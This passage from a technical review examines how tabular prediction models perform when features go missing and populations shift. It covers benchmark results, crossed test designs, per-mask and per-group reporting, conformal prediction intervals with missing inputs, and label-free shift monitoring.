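A team can't learn from either guarantee what people in the target population are hiding. It can estimate this directly if it is allowed to verify the missing values for a random sample of those who left them blank. It would need to repeat the check as people adjust to each new version of the model.

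## How do current models perform under both problems, and how should they be tested?

Most published tests change either the available features or the population. A few change both, but these rarely separate the joint effect from the effects of each problem alone.

### Removing features from one population

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance 24 tabular models lose when features disappear after training. It used 12 public datasets, four each for binary classification, multiclass classification and regression. The models were three kinds of boosted trees, 18 neural networks, the general language model Llama3-8B, and two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM and UniPredict.

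The researchers removed features in four ways: individually, in increasing order of correlation with the label, in decreasing order of correlation, and at random. For random removal, they averaged over up to 10,000 combinations of features at each level. They always replaced a removed feature with its training mean, or with its most common value if it was categorical. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the binary tasks, relative to each model's accuracy with complete inputs.

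| Features removed | LightGBM | CatBoost | TabPFN | Simple neural network (MLP) | TabLLM | UniPredict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6.5% | −3.5% | −4.8% | −2.4% | −2.2% | −1.9% |
| 40% | −19.2% | −10.5% | −11.8% | −6.2% | −4.2% | −3.8% |
| 60% | −24.9% | −15.5% | −16.5% | −10.7% | −5.6% | −5.8% |
| 80% | −31.0% | −23.8% | −23.5% | −18.5% | −6.6% | −7.4% |

In regression, CatBoost's root mean squared error rose by 25% when a fifth of the features were missing and by 92% when three fifths were. TabTransformer's error rose by only 0.3% with four fifths missing, but it ranked 19th of 20 models on complete inputs.

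A small relative loss can therefore mean that a model hardly used its inputs, as with the linear model trained with 50% masking. On a credit-risk dataset, five of the neural networks had the same 69.5% accuracy with complete inputs and after losing any one of the 20 features. They had probably learned to give every customer the same answer. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 75.0% with complete inputs to 64.5% without the feature most correlated with the label.

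Cheng and colleagues conclude that models that do better on complete inputs also tend to do better when features are missing. There are large exceptions. For example, ModernNCA ranked first on the binary tasks with complete inputs but 22nd of 24 when a fifth of the features were missing.

The results for removing every feature are hard to believe, because mean filling then makes all the records identical and a model can only make the same prediction for each one. On a dataset of business listings, several models score 71.3% accuracy, which is presumably the share of the more common class, but LightGBM reaches 89.0% and CatBoost 89.2%. Either some information remained in the inputs or the scores are wrong. UniPredict also keeps 82% of its accuracy on the multi-category tasks without any features, while CatBoost keeps 48%. Until these figures are explained, the language models' lead in the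 table is uncertain too.

The benchmark also measures each feature's importance by its correlation with the label. Across datasets, the sum of these correlations over the removed features has a correlation of 0.74 with the fall in performance. Part of this relation is automatic, because the sum grows with the number of features removed. Correlation with the label can also be a poor guide to how much performance will fall without a feature. In the regression example, $X_1$ has no correlation with $Y$ in the source, so this measure would rank it as the least important feature, but filling it with its mean raises the complete-data predictor's risk from 1 to 10.

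### How mean filling changes the ranking

Cheng and colleagues filled missing values with the mean for every model so that differences in how the models handle missing values would not affect the comparison. But teams deploy a model together with a method for handling missing values, and the choice of method changes which model scores best. The next table shows average performance with half the features removed.

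| Model | Its own method | Mean filling | Random filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.741 | 0.803 | 0.698 |
| CatBoost | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.702 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.720 | 0.681 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 0.639 | 0.803 | 0.585 |

With mean filling, the simple neural network moves from last place to a tie for first. It normally fills missing values with zero, so the improvement comes from using the mean instead. Llama3-8B falls from third place to last. It takes each record as a list, which can leave out missing items, whereas mean filling inserts false values.

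Neither column shows performance after retraining. Cheng and colleagues also trained models directly on the reduced sets of features, and these consistently outperformed the models that had lost features after training. In the regression example, the reduced predictor also does better in the source, with a risk of 1.9 compared with 10 for mean filling.

The benchmark doesn't change the population, so it can't measure how models perform when distribution shift and missing features occur together. It is also dated for TabPFN models, because its main comparison uses the original TabPFN and *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a much later version.

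### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model*, a network trained in advance on a very large number of datasets. Its training datasets are synthetic. To use it, a team supplies labelled records, called the *context*, together with the records to predict, and the network returns predictions without further training. During training, the context and the records to predict usually come from the same distribution, so TabPFN is trained on few examples of a shift between them.

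*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several tabular foundation models on three real datasets with shifted populations. All of them did worse after the shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on its type. The study doesn't report removing any features.

*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing both problems together. The researchers used six foundation models to predict diseases from the abundance of gut bacteria in six datasets. They left the context intact and altered the records to predict in one of three ways: removing up to half of the species, adding zeros, or replacing zeros with plausible values. All three changes reduced performance, and replacing zeros reduced it most.

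Removing a species also shifts the remaining features, because the abundances in each record must add up to 1. If three species make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a sample, removing the first raises the others to 60% and 40%. The patients are the same, so this shift is more like the recalibrated instrument in target C than a new population.

Perciballi and colleagues attribute the losses to the shift because their experiment protects the species that best predict the disease. To choose the protected species, they removed the highest-ranked species one by one until a random forest trained on the rest lost more than 0.03 in area under the ROC curve. Until the last removal, the remaining species still predicted the disease almost as well as the full set, so the unprotected species contain a good deal of information. Missing that information may explain part of the losses.

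A reduced predictor is unusually easy to build with these models, because a team can delete the same columns from the context, rescale it if necessary, and run the model again. Future tests should include this comparison, since a model that does badly with an intact context may do well when the context has the same columns removed. Deleting the columns would not correct for a change in $p(x_m \mid x_o)$, because the labels in the context still come from the source.

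Adaptation to population shift has had limited success so far. Drift-Resilient TabPFN is a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic data whose distribution changes over time. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 14 datasets and found that every shift that had been harmful remained harmful, and that it made performance worse on three datasets.

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using the records it receives. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) points out that such methods often assume access to target information that a team may not have. The survey *Deep Learning within Tabular Data* (2025) lists test-time adaptation and shifts in which the set of features changes as directions for future work on tables. For video and sound, Li and colleagues' method and the "Mix" test in *Smoothing the Shift* already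 address a missing modality and a corrupted one together.

### The sore-throat simulation

*Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* simulates patients using three invented models of how symptoms relate to streptococcal infection. The study ran each model 30 times, with 2,000 patients for training, 1,000 for calibrating the predicted probabilities and 3,000 for each test. In training, 10% of patients had the infection and each of nine fields was missing 10% of the time. The table gives Brier scores for three of the study's methods. Kumo is a tabular foundation model. We calculated the last column from the stated prevalences.

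| Test condition | Logistic regression | XGBoost with symptom-group summaries | Kumo | Predicting 10% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| 30% missing, completely at random | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.090 |
| 30% missing, depending on observed fields | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.071 | 0.090 |
| 30% missing, depending on the hidden value | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.090 |
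| Prevalence 5% | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Prevalence 15% | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.130 |
| Symptoms less informative | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.090 |

Missing values do the most harm when a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself. In that condition, the odds that a finding is missing are about six times as high when it is positive as when it is negative. The models learned from data with values missing at random, so they treat a missing value as uninformative even though it now suggests a positive finding.

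The change in how symptoms relate to the disease is far more damaging than missing inputs. Kumo's score (lower is better) is 23% below that of a constant prediction in the original condition and 16% below it in the worst missingness condition, but only about 1% below it when the symptoms become less informative.

The study does not test the two problems together. It applies the 30% missingness rates only to the original test patients and uses separate test sets for the changes in prevalence and symptoms. Adding Kumo's score increases for the worst missingness condition and for the less informative symptoms gives a predicted combined score of about 0.095, worse than a constant prediction. The actual score would probably be lower, since a model that already does little better than a constant prediction has little accuracy left to lose.

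None of the population changes is a covariate shift, so even a combined condition would differ from the joint problem in the regression example. In two of the three families, the study changes prevalence by changing $p(y \mid x)$ directly, and in the third, the change is an ordinary label shift. The change in symptoms also alters the relation between complete records and the label.

### A crossed test

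To measure the joint effect, a test needs complete and incomplete records from both the source and the target. The most convenient target is a second site that measures every feature and also knows the outcomes, because the team can then hide features itself. The test has five steps:

1. Hold out labelled, complete records from both populations.
2. Make a second copy of each record with the gaps expected at deployment. Masks copied from real records preserve the combinations in which features go missing together.
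3. Run every method on both copies, which gives four risks per method.
4. Add three reference models: a constant prediction, a reduced predictor trained on the source, and a reduced predictor trained on separate labelled target records.
5. Report all four risks and the interaction defined earlier, with an uncertainty interval that accounts for using the same records twice.

The reference models help identify which remedy might work. The difference in error between the two reduced predictors on target records estimates how much error the outdated fit causes. If the better of the two still performs much worse than the complete-data predictor, the team needs more information rather than better adaptation.

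Methods should not be ranked by the interaction alone. In the regression example, mean filling raises the risk from 1 to 10 in both populations, so its interaction is zero. The reduced predictor has an interaction of 6.48, but its target risk is 8.38, which is lower than mean filling's 10.

Existing tests lack some of the combinations of source or new domain with complete or incomplete inputs. Dong and colleagues removed modalities in a new domain, but measuring the interaction between shift and missingness also requires matching results from the source domain. Zhou and colleagues used intensive-care records from hospitals that probably differ in both their patients and their record-keeping, and nobody knows what the complete records would have contained.

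A team with no target data might test a model by hiding features in source records, as TabFSBench does. This test can't reveal the joint failure because its result depends only on the source distribution. For the reduced predictor, it gives a risk of 1.9 whether the model will be deployed on target A, where its risk is 8.38, or target B, where its risk is 1.98. The test can also favour the wrong method, as with the slopes of 0.1 and 0.5 earlier. Testing more source records or more masks doesn't help, because every record still reflects the source's $p(x_m \mid x_o)$.

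### Results by mask and by group

An overall average risk depends on how common each mask is. In target A, a system that uses the complete-data predictor for complete records and the reduced predictor for the rest has an average risk of 1.74 if 10% of records lack $X_1$ and 4.69 if half do, even though the risk for incomplete records is 8.38 in both cases. Reporting results separately for each mask shows the risk for incomplete records directly and lets a team recompute the average when the mix of masks changes.

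*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews models whose parameters depend on context, written $f(x; \theta(c))$, and proposes measuring robustness separately in each context. If the context $c$ is the mask, a test should change the mask while keeping the patients the same. It should include masks that never occurred in training, since a network can fit every training mask and still fail on a complete record, as in Zhu and colleagues' two-mask example. It should also compare scattered gaps with gaps that remove a whole group of related features, keeping the overall rate of missing values the same.

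Tests should report scores for each group of people as well as the overall score, because one group's score can change much more than the overall score does. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted TabPFN and tested it on transfers between three US states. One version of the method raised the average score over three transfers from 78.15 to 78.54, but it raised the score of the worst-served group from 64.17 to 68.32. On the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, the worst group's score fell from 71.86 to 66.43, while the overall score fell by less than one point.

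The worst result among many small groups is partly due to chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of 20 masks and the test has 25 records per mask. The lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 64% on average. A team can avoid this exaggeration by finding the worst mask in one half of the test records and measuring its accuracy in the other half. Where there are enough records, the team should also measure accuracy for each combination of group and mask, since a model may fail only when a particular feature is missing for a particular group.

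### Prediction sets when inputs are missing

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into sets or intervals that contain the true label with a chosen frequency, called the *coverage*. In the simplest version, the team measures the trained model's errors on separate labelled calibration records. For 90% coverage, it finds the smallest margin that covers about 90% of those errors, then extends the interval by that margin on each side of every new prediction. If calibration and deployment records come from the same distribution, the intervals contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. For the reduced predictor in the regression example, the interval is about ±2.27 in the source.

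That guarantee holds only on average over all records. Suppose half the source records lack $X_1$ and the team uses one interval width for all of them. A width of ±1.98 gives 90% coverage overall, but about 95% for complete records and 85% for incomplete ones. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran et al., 2023) reports the same problem in a simulation with three features. Standard methods fell far below their 90% target when the most important feature was missing, and more training data did not fix this.

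The paper therefore aims for *mask-conditional validity*, which means 90% coverage for each mask separately. It hides values in the calibration records so that their masks match the new record's. In the example, hiding $X_1$ in all the calibration records gives intervals of ±2.27 for records that lack it and restores their coverage to 90%.

Later work extends this approach to other missingness mechanisms. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves mask-conditional validity only for values missing completely at random, although its simulations reached target coverage under the other mechanisms too. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee for general mechanisms. They fill the gaps in the calibration records by multiple imputation, apply the new record's mask, and reweight the results to correct for the difference.

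*Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that requiring full coverage for every mask can make the prediction sets useless. For example, a team that calibrates only on records that naturally have a given mask needs at least nine of them to get a finite 90% interval. With fewer than nine, the only interval with guaranteed coverage includes every possible value.

These methods handle missing values but don't correct for a new population. In target A, the reduced predictor's errors have a variance of 8.38 instead of 1.9, so an interval of ±2.27 contains the true value only 57% of the time. In target B, the same interval contains the true value 89% of the time.

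Weighted conformal prediction, the usual correction for covariate shift, gives more weight to calibration records that resemble the target's. Here the team can compute weights only from $X_2$, and these weights leave the interval at ±2.27 and the coverage in target A at 57%, just as they left the estimated risk at 1.9. The guarantee for weighted intervals requires the label to depend on the observed features in the same way in both populations, which is no longer true without $X_1$. Calibrating on labelled target records would restore 90% coverage by widening the interval to about ±4.76. Refitting the slope on such records as well would narrow the interval to about ±3.86.

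### Monitoring without labels

Without labels, a team can monitor how often values are missing, which ones are missing together, and how the observed features are distributed. In the regression example, the team would soon notice the higher variance of $X_2$, but it would not know whether it faced target A, where the predictor fails, or target B, where the predictor does almost as well as before. Nguyen and colleagues make the same general criticism of tests that compare input distributions, because these tests also raise alarms for harmless shifts.

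Their own monitor, CALD, is for tabular foundation models and tries to detect only harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own earlier predictions for a new, unlabelled batch while still predicting the labels of a held-out set of source records. If the new batch resembles the source, these aims conflict and the error on the labelled records stays high. The network can satisfy both aims more easily when the batch differs from the source, so CALD raises an alarm if this error is lower than in nearly all of the trial runs with source batches.

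In the main comparison, on 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms. With 99 trial runs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, its actual rate is proven to be at most 6%, but only if all settings are fixed in advance, which they were not in this comparison. The proof that CALD detects shifts covers only very large ones, and the proof's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it.

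A monitor that uses only the observed inputs and the predictor's outputs cannot detect some harmful shifts. It must raise an alarm equally often in targets A and B. In Johansson and colleagues' two-feature problem, it would detect nothing even though every prediction was wrong.

With ten randomly chosen labelled records, the team would have a 94% chance of detecting the failure in target A by testing whether the reduced predictor's squared error is higher than in the source, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Smaller failures require more labels. When outcomes take months or years to arrive, the team can get an earlier warning by measuring the missing feature in a random sample of new records, which shows whether $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ has changed.
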